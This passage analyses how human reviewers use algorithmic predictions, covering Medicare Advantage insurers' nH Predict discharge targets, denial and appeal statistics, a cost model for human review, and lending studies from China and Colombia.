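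Lenders could test whether reviewers notice the system's errors by giving them old applications with known outcomes and adding some wrong recommendations. This would measure the correction rate and the wrongful override rate without putting new applicants at risk. The files would have to include the information reviewers could normally get, such as notes of phone calls, or the test would make reviewers look worse than they are. The test would also have to resemble ordinary work, with the same time limits and few planted errors, because reviewers who expect one in five recommendations to be wrong will look harder than usual.

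## Whether employers' targets decide how claims reviewers use a prediction

A reviewer can know that a prediction is wrong and follow it anyway, because the employer tracks departures from it or leaves no time to challenge it. The insurer's records would look the same as under automation bias, where the reviewer trusts the software too much. In both cases, payment stops on the date the software predicted. The remedies differ, because a clearer explanation on the screen might help a reviewer who trusts the software too much, but not one who already disagrees with it and is afraid of losing the job.

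Knowing what reviewers thought before they decided would help show whether targets determine how they use a prediction. Seeing what happened when the employer dropped the target but kept the software would also help, because reviewers who believed the prediction would keep following it and the others would stop.

Much of the evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed amount per member, so they gain when they spend less on care. The main dispute is over post-acute care, the expensive care that patients need after leaving hospital. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost of a stay in a skilled nursing facility at about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home.

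### A predicted discharge date

naviHealth manages post-acute care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought it in 2020. Its program, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million earlier ones, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It then estimates how many days the patient will need and gives a target discharge date.

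Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, used internal documents and employee interviews to describe how staff got this date. A case manager entered the patient's diagnoses and answered questions such as how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the program estimated a stay of 17 days. The case manager collected the medical records and decided whether to ask for a longer stay or recommend that payment end. A naviHealth physician made the final decision.

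naviHealth also told staff to time their progress reviews to fit the projected date, so the prediction influenced when anyone checked whether a patient was ready to leave. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and providers in several states noticed that coverage often ended on the predicted day. The timing of reviews may partly explain this. If the projected date is day 17, and a reviewer first looks closely that day and finds the patient ready, coverage ends then even if the reviewer ignored the prediction. But the timing can't explain why coverage ended for patients who clearly weren't ready.

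In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, it tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to patients as a group, so if the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days.

That is a very narrow margin for one case manager's patients. Suppose the program is right on average and predicts 17 days for each of 20 patients, or 340 days in total. If individual stays have a standard deviation of eight days, chance alone would typically move the total by about 36 days, or more than 10%, in either direction. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would exceed the limit almost half the time.

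The 2023 calculation also included short stays, such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If these stays counted at their actual length, a patient who deteriorated and went back on day 5 of a predicted 17-day stay left the case manager 12 days to use on another patient.

A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look at the reasons if a case manager missed it, and would not apply it to an individual patient's care. A company-wide target makes more statistical sense, because over 100,000 patients the same chance variation would come to only about 0.15% of total days. But the 1% figure also appeared in a document listing a case manager's own performance goals.

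### Whether the staff believed the prediction

The case managers who spoke to Ross and Herman often didn't believe the prediction. One was immediately sceptical of the 17-day estimate for the man with the broken shoulder. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained in internal messages that patients they had marked as not ready were losing coverage, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. Several former employees said the program had helped them understand what patients needed, and that the problem was how managers applied it.

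Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. She blamed the late paperwork on her workload. Another case manager had 27 patients, down from 40 in one recent week. Managers also questioned whether employees who repeatedly departed from the prediction needed retraining.

This looks much more like compliance than automation bias, but it may not be typical. The reporters relied on a few current and former employees, most of them anonymous, and unhappy employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. A case manager who trusted the prediction completely might never have noticed anything to complain about. The evidence that the targets existed is stronger because it includes company documents.

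Much less is known about why the physicians agreed to end payment. A supervisor told staff that one physician who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A physician who skips the notes may trust the prediction, have too many cases or care mainly about cost. naviHealth said it trains its physicians to read all the documents and apply Medicare's rules.

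An earlier case suggests that targets alone don't explain how reviewers use a prediction. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which used naviHealth, stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes that month described severe pain and said she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days to argue that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative."

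This was before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and three years before the 3% target. The medical director may have believed the number or may have wanted a precise figure to support a decision already made.

### Automation and denials at UnitedHealthcare

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined an earlier decision, whether the insurer would pay for a patient to enter a facility. Its Democratic majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The table shows the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare initially refused. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals take patients who still need hospital-level treatment.

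| Year | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 22.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care rose from roughly 26,000 in 2020 to 74,000 in 2022. At 2020 rates, the company would have refused about 35,000 of the 2022 requests. Skilled nursing made up about 83% of requests in both years, so the rise did not come from a shift towards the facilities the company refuses most often. Its denial rate for all kinds of care barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

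During this period the company was automating parts of the process. In April 2021, an internal committee approved a tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which shows a nurse or doctor the main evidence for a request. According to the minutes, the tool was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case." When committee members asked about the risk of bias, they were told that the clinician had to verify that the evidence was acceptable. In tests, the tool shortened the average review by six to ten minutes.

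The time saved is hard to judge without knowing how long a review took before. A clinician can verify everything the tool finds and still miss a relevant page that it didn't flag. If the tool points to a note saying that a patient walked 50 feet, checking the note won't reveal that the patient fell the next day. To find that out, the clinician has to read more of the record, which reduces the time saved.

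The committee also considered an "auto authorization model", which approved some requests and sent the rest to staff. Among other things, it considered how often UnitedHealthcare currently refused a service and how much money an automatic approval would save in reviewers' time. In early tests, cases took less time and the denial rate rose. According to the minutes, the rate rose because the new process had found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model in May.

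Senate staff read the minutes as meaning that clinicians denied more requests when they used the model, not that the model itself denied them. UnitedHealthcare's explanation may be right, in which case the model helped reviewers correct mistaken approvals. But reviewers may also have become more suspicious of any request that the software had not approved. Finding out would require clinicians who had not seen the software's result to re-examine the extra denials.

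### Why the timing does not prove the cause

Denials and automation increased together at UnitedHealthcare. Automation may have sped up the increase in denials, but something else seems to have started it. The denial rate for skilled nursing nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020, before the internal committee first met in February 2021 and before naviHealth's first full year of managing this care for UnitedHealthcare, in 2022.

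The other two insurers don't show the same pattern. Humana had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022. CVS's rate stayed between 18% and 20%, even though the company introduced an AI program in 2021 to reduce spending on skilled nursing. The pandemic complicates all these comparisons, since insurers suspended some authorization rules when hospitals were full.

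It is also unclear whether nH Predict affected admissions. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a care coordinator using it to choose the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the program decided admissions. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used the program to screen requests for skilled nursing until the summer of 2023.

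The length-of-stay target applied to patients already in a facility, so the Senate figures can't show whether it had an effect, even if nH Predict did influence admissions.

### Pressure without a prediction

Humana's case shows that an insurer can push reviewers towards denials without software. In November and December 2021, more than 100 reviewers attended each of two training sessions on long-term acute care hospitals. The correct answer in both sample cases was a denial, and the December slides stressed the high cost of these hospitals. Humana's denial rate for them rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no documents showing that predictive software was responsible.

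The training may have had less effect than these figures suggest. Much of the increase was a return to the rate before the pandemic, as Humana had refused 57.3% of such requests in 2019. The rate was also already 49.5% in 2021, and the training sessions took place only at the end of that year.

In 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient requests would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It estimated that 225,000 denials would save $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. These figures cover all its business, not just Medicare Advantage. By these estimates, a manager who wants to save money gains more from one additional denial than from automatically approving a hundred requests.

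CVS also used a one-sided definition of a mistake when it tested a model on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. It counted a mistake whenever the model approved a request that staff thought CVS should refuse, even if staff were wrong. Setting the model to approve more requests raised the mistake rate from 1.5% to 2.1% and turned an estimated saving of $3.6 million into a loss of more than $400,000. CVS did not use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing.

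Staffing and the way managers measure success can also put pressure on reviewers. In January 2019, CVS expected 16% more requests for surgery and other procedures in the division that included Medicare Advantage, but a review team 9% smaller. Without automatic approvals, each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests. In a 2022 email, a manager implied that a plan to send fewer "unnecessary" cases to doctors would succeed if the doctors refused a larger share of the cases they received. Doctors who knew this would have a reason to refuse doubtful requests, whatever the software recommended.

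CVS said its software could not make final denials. Its reviewers could see the software's recommendations, but CVS said it did not direct them to read the recommendations or base decisions on them.

### About one second per claim

Cigna faces a class action over a system called PxDx. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of the insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the complaint alleges PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

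If that is accurate, neither automation bias nor fear of missing a target explains the decisions very well. A doctor can't read a claim in a second, let alone compare it with the patient's records. In effect, Cigna would have decided the claims when it wrote the rules for the batch, and the doctor would only have signed them. Signing that quickly might be reasonable for a simple, reliable rule, such as one that refuses duplicate bills, but not for a claim that depended on the patient's condition.

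These are allegations, and Cigna is fighting the case. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of three million people (Hoff 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Reversals on appeal

Insurers reverse many denials when patients appeal, and critics often treat the share reversed as the system's error rate. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examines skilled nursing requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. These companies covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

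The insurers refused 12% of the requests, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 23% across insurers. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth, which processed half of all the requests, refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed naviHealth denials. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that its members appealed, according to a letter to the company from two senators on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

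At the average rates, patients would appeal 180 of 1,000 denials and win 171. Nobody reconsiders the other 820, so the overall share of wrong denials depends on what one assumes about them. The table counts a denial as wrong if the appeal succeeded and correct if it failed.

| Share of the 820 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 17.1% |
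| 13% | 278 | 27.8% |
| 50% | 581 | 58.1% |
| 95% | 950 | 95.0% |

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 95% too high. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or have no one to help them, so we can't assume that all 820 denials were right.

The 13% in the table comes from an earlier study in which HHS OIG re-examined a sample of denials from 2019, including those that nobody had appealed. It found that 13% of the refused authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This is a much better way to estimate an error rate, although the sample is old and covered many kinds of care. If 13% of the 1,000 denials in the example were wrong, that would be 130, fewer than the 171 that insurers reversed. Skilled nursing denials may be wrong more often than average, or insurers may reverse some correct denials.

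The provider may have sent a missing record only with the appeal, as can happen with resubmitted WISeR requests. In late 2022, an internal UnitedHealthcare group discussing the company's high reversal rate wanted to collect better medical information at the start and use machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. Senate staff suspected that the company was mainly trying to get those cases right, not to reduce wrongful denials in general.

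Insurers may also reverse a denial to avoid losing in front of an outside reviewer. A Humana training presentation said that such losses affected the company's star rating, the public score that helps people choose a plan. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suggests this as one possible reason insurers reverse so many denials themselves.

Reversals are less common for the most expensive care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* cites the inspector general's figures, which show that insurers denied 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% for long-term care hospitals. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. For inpatient rehabilitation,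 the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The insurers may have received different kinds of cases or treated similar appeals differently.

The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is also a reversal rate. It comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleging that about 90% of appeals against the denials succeeded but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would not be reviewed on appeal.

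Appeals can also become a target. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. Judging case managers by how often their patients appeal could make them more careful about recommending denials, but it could also lead them to talk patients out of appealing. naviHealth said it asked patients about their appeals so that it could resolve problems and improve its service.

### The insurers' answers

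UnitedHealth denies that AI decides whether patients receive care. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors decide when to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria and not "a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric." It said that naviHealth neither used the program to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. naviHealth described nH Predict as a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and at home. It also told Bloomberg Law that the lawsuit has no merit, according to The Hospitalist. Humana similarly said that only physicians deny coverage, based on patients' needs, medical judgement and government guidelines.

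The industry can also defend refusing some longer stays on broader grounds. Nursing homes have long had a financial reason to keep patients too long, and many patients prefer to recover at home, where the risk of infection is lower. Reviewers who never refused a longer stay would waste public money. Connole reports that America's Health Insurance Plans, the industry association, objected to the 2026 findings on skilled nursing.

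Targets can still affect the result even if all of this is true. A physician may make every final decision, but the case manager chooses which patients to recommend for a longer stay, and the target applies to the case manager. California's rule that only a clinician may refuse care would not prevent the target from influencing those recommendations. UnitedHealth's denial that it gives staff such incentives is more relevant, but it is hard to reconcile with the goals document.

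*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* may reveal more about the company's software than about its employees' incentives. A federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it "was designed to supplant physician decision-making." The plaintiffs can also see documents on the company's oversight of AI and on staff training. But the court refused their request for documents about employee incentives for using the program, according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026).

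### Changing the rules and keeping the software

naviHealth changed one set of instructions in November 2023. Until then, its nurses and therapists could not approve skilled nursing for certain groups of patients, including most people who already lived in nursing homes. They had to send those requests to physicians, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed this but also said it did not know its denial rates. After the change, frontline staff could approve nursing home residents who met the criteria in another software tool, InterQual.

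In June 2024, naviHealth still refused skilled nursing to nursing home residents more than three times as often as to other members, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Its denial rate for residents was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers. Denials for these patients should have fallen a lot if the old instructions had been the main obstacle, but there are no comparable figures from before the change, so the rate may have fallen from an even higher level. Staff may also have kept to old habits, or found that InterQual left them little more freedom than before.

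UnitedHealthcare's overall rate for skilled nursing was 12.9% that month, almost the same as its 12.6% in 2022. The senators present this as evidence that the problem has lasted or grown worse. They don't mention that the company's rate for inpatient rehabilitation fell from 71.4% to 66%.

An insurer could test the effect of a target by removing it from randomly chosen teams while every team kept the same software. Suppose each group of teams had 100 patients who still qualified for care on the predicted date. If teams with the target stopped payment for 40 of them and teams without it for 15, the target would account for 25 of the 40. To measure the effect of the prediction, the insurer would also need teams that had no target and could not see the predicted date. If those teams stopped payment for 10 patients, seeing the prediction would account for another five.

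The same test would work for adjusters who handle damaged cars or flooded kitchens. We can't tell from the Medicare Advantage investigations whether targets matter as much for those adjusters. A motor insurer can later check its estimates against repair bills, but when a patient goes home early, there is no record of how a longer stay would have turned out.

In either business, people who don't know which team handled a case would have to judge whether the decision was right. Otherwise, if denials fell after the insurer dropped the target, it would be unclear whether reviewers had become more accurate or only more generous.

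## When human review is worth its cost

Human review can cost a firm more than the corrections are worth, even when the reviewer corrects more decisions than they spoil. The firm pays for the reviewer's time on every case they review, including the great majority that the software got right, and the customer waits while someone reads the file. Whether review is worth its cost depends on how accurate the reviewer is, what mistakes cost, how long a review takes and which cases the reviewer sees.

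### What a review costs

The most visible cost of human review is time, which varies widely. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, timed credit committees at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Committees of three or four people spent about 4.7 minutes on each application, or 14 to 19 minutes of staff time. Officers at the Chinese small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied spend about half an hour interviewing each applicant. German risk analysts usually make one or two decisions a day. In insurance, CVS estimated internally that approving inpatient requests automatically would save at most about $76 per request in staff costs.

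None of these figures covers the full cost of review. The Colombian figure leaves out the loan officer's visit to the borrower's business before the committee meets, and CVS's leaves out the time hospitals spend preparing requests.

Human review delays every case sent to a person, even if the software was right. A patient may wait for treatment, and a borrower may go to another lender or give up, as many did when LendingClub asked them for verification.

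Training is a fixed cost per reviewer, so it adds the most to the cost of each case at firms whose reviewers leave quickly. If it costs $6,000 to train someone who handles 3,000 cases before quitting, training adds $2 per case.

Firms easily overlook the cost of wrongful overrides because they are never billed for it. When a reviewer refuses a good borrower, the borrower goes to another lender. Reviewer capacity is also easy to overlook until it runs out, as it did for car lenders that could not hire underwriters quickly during the pandemic. When reviewers are fully booked, reviewing one case means leaving another unreviewed.

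### Pricing one case

The value of reviewing a case is

*V* = *p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·H* − *c*

Here *p* is the system's error rate, *d* the correction rate and *f* the wrongful override rate. *L* is the loss a correction avoids, *H* is the harm a wrongful override does, and *c* is now the cost of the review, including any delay and training.

In the earlier example of 50 errors in 1,000 cases, suppose the reviewer corrects 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 2% of right ones. If every mistake costs $1,000, whether the system or the reviewer makes it, corrections save an average of $20 a case (0.05 × 0.4 × $1,000) and wrongful overrides cost $19 (0.95 × 0.02 × $1,000). If each review also costs $15, for half an hour at $30 an hour, reviewing loses $14 a case, or $14,000 for the batch.

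Cheaper reviewers would not help much, because the reviewer's judgement adds only $1 a case before subtracting their pay. A more careful reviewer might help, since one who corrected as many errors but never made a correct output wrong would gain the firm $5 a case. Higher stakes help surprisingly little when they raise *L* and *H* together. In this example, each mistake would have to cost $15,000 before review broke even.

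*L* and *H* are rarely equal in practice. If a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on one that defaults, a reviewer who turns refusals into approvals has to be right at least ten times out of eleven for the lender to break even. A reviewer who turns approvals into refusals can be wrong nine times out of ten and still save the lender money, but nine applicants who would have repaid are then refused for each default avoided.

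### Sending the reviewer only some cases

The same reviewer becomes worth paying for if the firm can tell roughly where the errors are. Suppose the system flags 200 of the 1,000 cases and 20% of those are wrong. Corrections are then worth $80 per flagged case, wrongful overrides cost $16 and the review still costs $15, leaving a net gain of $49.

The other 800 cases contain the remaining ten errors, and most of the benefit of selective review comes from leaving these cases unreviewed. Reviewing them as well would lose about $30 each, or $23,800 in total, and turn a gain of $9,800 on the flagged cases into a loss of $14,000 on the whole batch.

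The result depends heavily on the quality of the flags and on how hard the flagged cases are for people.

| Cases reviewed | Error rate | Correction rate | Wrongful override rate | Value per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 2% | −$14 | −$14,000 |
| 200, good flags | 20% | 40% | 2% | +$49 | +$9,800 |
| 200, weak flags | 10% | 40% | 2% | +$7 | +$1,400 |
| 200, flags no better than chance | 5% | 40% | 2% | −$14 | −$2,800 |
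| 200, good flags but harder cases | 20% | 20% | 5% | −$15 | −$3,000 |

With this reviewer, review is worthwhile only if the error rate among flagged cases is above 8.3%. The flags therefore have to find a third of the errors in a fifth of the cases, which is not demanding. The last row is more worrying, because good flags are worthless if the software has low confidence in exactly the cases that people also find hard. Underwriters in the American car loan experiment fell furthest behind the model on complex loans.

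A firm that reviews only flagged cases also no longer learns which errors the flags miss. Checking 20 randomly chosen unflagged cases in each batch would lose it about $600. That is a cheap way to learn whether the flags still work, although with ten errors in 800 cases it would take many batches to be sure.

If reviewers don't have time for every worthwhile case, the firm should rank cases by value per hour of review. A case worth $49 that takes half an hour brings in $98 an hour, while one worth $30 that takes ten minutes brings in $180. Sorting only by the size of the possible mistake would often put the slower case first.

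### When the firm pays and the customer gains

A firm will usually calculate *V* from its own losses. When an insurer wrongly refuses treatment, the patient bears most of the loss and the insurer may save money, so the insurer's *L* can be negative.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 refusals, 50 are wrong, and the reviewer is as good as the one above. Each treatment costs the insurer $1,000, and a patient who needs it would be $10,000 worse off without it. Averaged over all the refusals reviewed, correcting 40% of the wrongful ones is worth $200 per refusal to patients. On the same basis, the insurer pays $20 for treatments it should have covered, $19 for unnecessary ones that the reviewer approves by mistake, and $15 for the review. The insurer therefore loses $54 per refusal, while patients and insurer together gain $146.

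The review in this example is clearly worthwhile, but no insurer would choose it on financial grounds. A law can require it, as California's does for refusals of care, or a regulator could instead fine insurers for wrongful refusals. For the review to pay for itself, each correction would have to save the insurer $2,700 in fines or other losses. If regulators discovered only one wrongful refusal in five, each fine would have to be $13,500.

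The calculation looks much less favourable if reviewers can also turn approvals into refusals, because patients would then suffer from wrongful overrides as well as benefit from corrections. That is a good reason to have people review only the software's refusals, as long as wrongful approvals cost little. With large loans they are expensive, and a loan can also hurt a borrower who can't repay it.

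### Half an hour with each borrower

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how much money human reviewers make for a firm. They studied a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that has tried three ways of making decisions. Loan officers decided on their own from 2016 to 2020, and an AI decided on its own from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then gave officers the final say, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24% and it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. It hired experienced officers from other institutions for the job.

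The AI uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal and suggests a credit line, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer meets online with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The table compares the officers' terms with the AI's. The profit in the AI column is an estimate of what each loan would have earned under the AI's recommendation.

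| Average per loan | AI | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line (CNY) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (CNY) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

The officers earned CNY 1,044 (8.6%) more per loan. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans, and their worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained. The average gain was only 0.2% of the money borrowed, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points.

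To find out when officers helped, Chen and colleagues looked at what the officers wrote, who the borrower was and when the decision was made. The figures below show how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was in each situation than in other loans, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. Estimates marked "n.s." could easily be due to chance.

| Situation | Share of loans | All 2024 | Jan–June | July–Dec |
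|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer notes family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20 (n.s.) | +0.79 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer writes a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 | +0.26 (n.s.) | +0.48 |
| Officer discusses business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02 (n.s.) | +0.47 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 (n.s.) |
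| Officer and borrower share a home province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 (n.s.) |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Application comes from a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 (n.s.) |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision falls just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | −0.22 (n.s.) | −0.85 |
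| Decision falls in a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00 (n.s.) | −0.60 |

The positive results fit the idea that officers add soft information. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. An AI with data only on the rising debt could not have inferred that the spending was over.

Personal ties had the opposite effect. An officer from the borrower's home province might know more about the borrower, but leniency seems to have outweighed any advantage this gave. Results were also worse in remote areas, perhaps because officers seldom travelled there to check on the staff who took the applications.

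Officers were under pressure to approve loans. A large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable decisions. The results for peak hours and holidays suggest that a reviewer's correction and override rates also depend on workload and fatigue, so a lender that saves money by giving each officer more cases may lose some of those savings through worse decisions.

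The results for borrowers with other loans, and for officers who asked for documents the AI had already processed, are weak evidence of algorithm aversion, though the researchers treat them as signs of it. Borrowers with several debts are riskier, and lending a risky borrower more than the AI suggested makes a default more costly, whatever the officer thinks of algorithms. An officer who requests a bank statement may also just be careful.

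### Paying officers for quality as well as quantity

Until July 2024, the company did not explicitly measure loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months.

Once officers' own pay depended on loan outcomes, comments about family support and business prospects were linked to much larger gains, and the losses linked to home ties and remote areas shrank. Officers who care about defaults have more reason to check whether a borrower's son will help with repayments. But the losses linked to falling behind colleagues grew, since the number of approvals still made up half of the evaluation. The losses from peak hours and from lending to people with other debts also grew. Chen and colleagues think officers relied less on the AI after the change, and that the added responsibility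 tired them more.

The study compares two halves of one year at one company, and no group of officers stayed under the old rules. Around the same time, the company also separated its lending department from the department that recruits borrowers. The improvement in the use of soft information is plausible, but the new evaluation may not have caused all of it.

The results could also help the lender decide which borrowers to interview. A rough calculation from the table and the overall average suggests that officers gained about 0.8 points on borrowers without other loans and lost about 0.7 on those with them. If the company followed the AI's recommendation for the second group, it would avoid 38% of the interviews and more than double the average gain. It should try this on a random sample first. The twelve factors, along with the month, industry and officer, account for only about 3% of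 the variation in what officers contributed, so they can't predict which individual loans an officer will improve.

### How solid the extra profit is

The officers' credit lines were 27% larger than the AI's, but their profit was less than 9% higher. Per CNY 100 of credit line, the officers earned about CNY 8.1 and the AI CNY 9.5. The officers' higher profit therefore depends heavily on their larger credit lines, and the difference in size accounts for more than a third of the variation in officers' contributions. A lender with money to spare should benefit from the extra CNY 1,044 in profit, but one that is short of funds could have lent the additional money to someone else.

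The cost of funds matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues discount future payments at Shibor, the rate at which banks in Shanghai lend to each other. A small lender probably pays more. If borrowers used all of the extra credit for a year, a funding cost three percentage points above Shibor would eliminate the officers' advantage.

The estimate of the AI's profit is also questionable. When the AI wanted to refuse a loan, the researchers assume that the lender would have refused it and, according to Chen and colleagues' slides, lent the money at the previous month's average rate. But they still base the repayments on those of the borrower the AI wanted to refuse, scaled to the amount the AI suggested.

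Suppose the AI recommends refusal with a suggested credit line of CNY 40,000, and the officer approves CNY 200,000. If the borrower repays, the comparison counts profit on the full CNY 200,000 for the officer but on only CNY 40,000 for the AI. If the borrower defaults, it counts a fifth of the loss against the AI, even though the AI correctly recommended refusal. Both assumptions make the AI look worse. In the data, at least a quarter of the officers' credit lines were five or more times the AI's.

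The researchers also assume that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher interest rates. This assumption favours the AI, because in a competitive market some borrowers would have gone to another lender. The officers may have cut rates to keep them.

Chen and colleagues also tried assuming that people borrow a fixed amount regardless of their credit limit, up to the limit the AI suggested. They consider this unrealistic because borrowers with larger limits do borrow more. The effects of soft information and fatigue became much weaker, and only two of the five measures of soft information were still clearly positive. The effects of personal ties and pressure held up better. They don't report a new figure for the average gain, which matters most for deciding whether the officers are worth their pay.

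Rejected applications are missing because Chinese privacy law did not allow the company to keep them. The researchers argue that this makes no difference, since officers rarely refuse anyone the AI approves, and when both refuse, the officer has added nothing. That argument is reasonable for measuring decision quality but not cost, because the company still pays for the half hour an officer spends with each applicant they then refuse.

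The researchers don't say how much officers receive in salary and bonus. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024. At CNY 1,044 each, that would bring in about CNY 827,000 a year, probably far more than an officer costs. The estimate based on the share of money borrowed is lower. A gain of 0.2% on an average credit line, drawn once in full, is about CNY 340 per loan, or CNY 268,000 per officer. The cost of interviews with rejected applicants, managers' time and visits to remote areas would have to be subtracted from that. Officers may well bring in more than they cost, but the study does not establish this.

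Borrowers gained larger loans, lower rates and more time to repay, and most would have received nothing from the AI. But about 16% of the loans had a payment more than ten days late. The company seldom loses the principal, partly because its collectors may shame borrowers into paying by contacting their relatives and business associates, and partly because, as the researchers note, China does not allow personal bankruptcy. When an officer lends someone too much, the lender may still profit even though the loan harms the borrower's family.

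### A score for credit committees in Colombia

At BancaMia, staff already made the lending decisions, and the bank wanted to know whether a score would make them cheaper. Most of its customers had no audited accounts, so loan officers collected the facts themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then discussed the application.

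A committee that couldn't decide could send the loan officer back for more information or refer the application to a regional manager. Both options were expensive. Regional managers earned a base wage four to eight times a loan officer's and supervised between 15 and 80 offices. Bonuses depended on loans issued and repaid, regardless of who approved them, so a committee lost little by referring a difficult case to the manager.

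Paravisini and Schoar ran a four-month experiment in eight bank branches with about 1,400 applications. When a committee was ready to discuss an application, a research assistant used a random number generator to decide whether the committee would see a credit score. The score contained no new facts, since the bank calculated it from the same file the committee already had.

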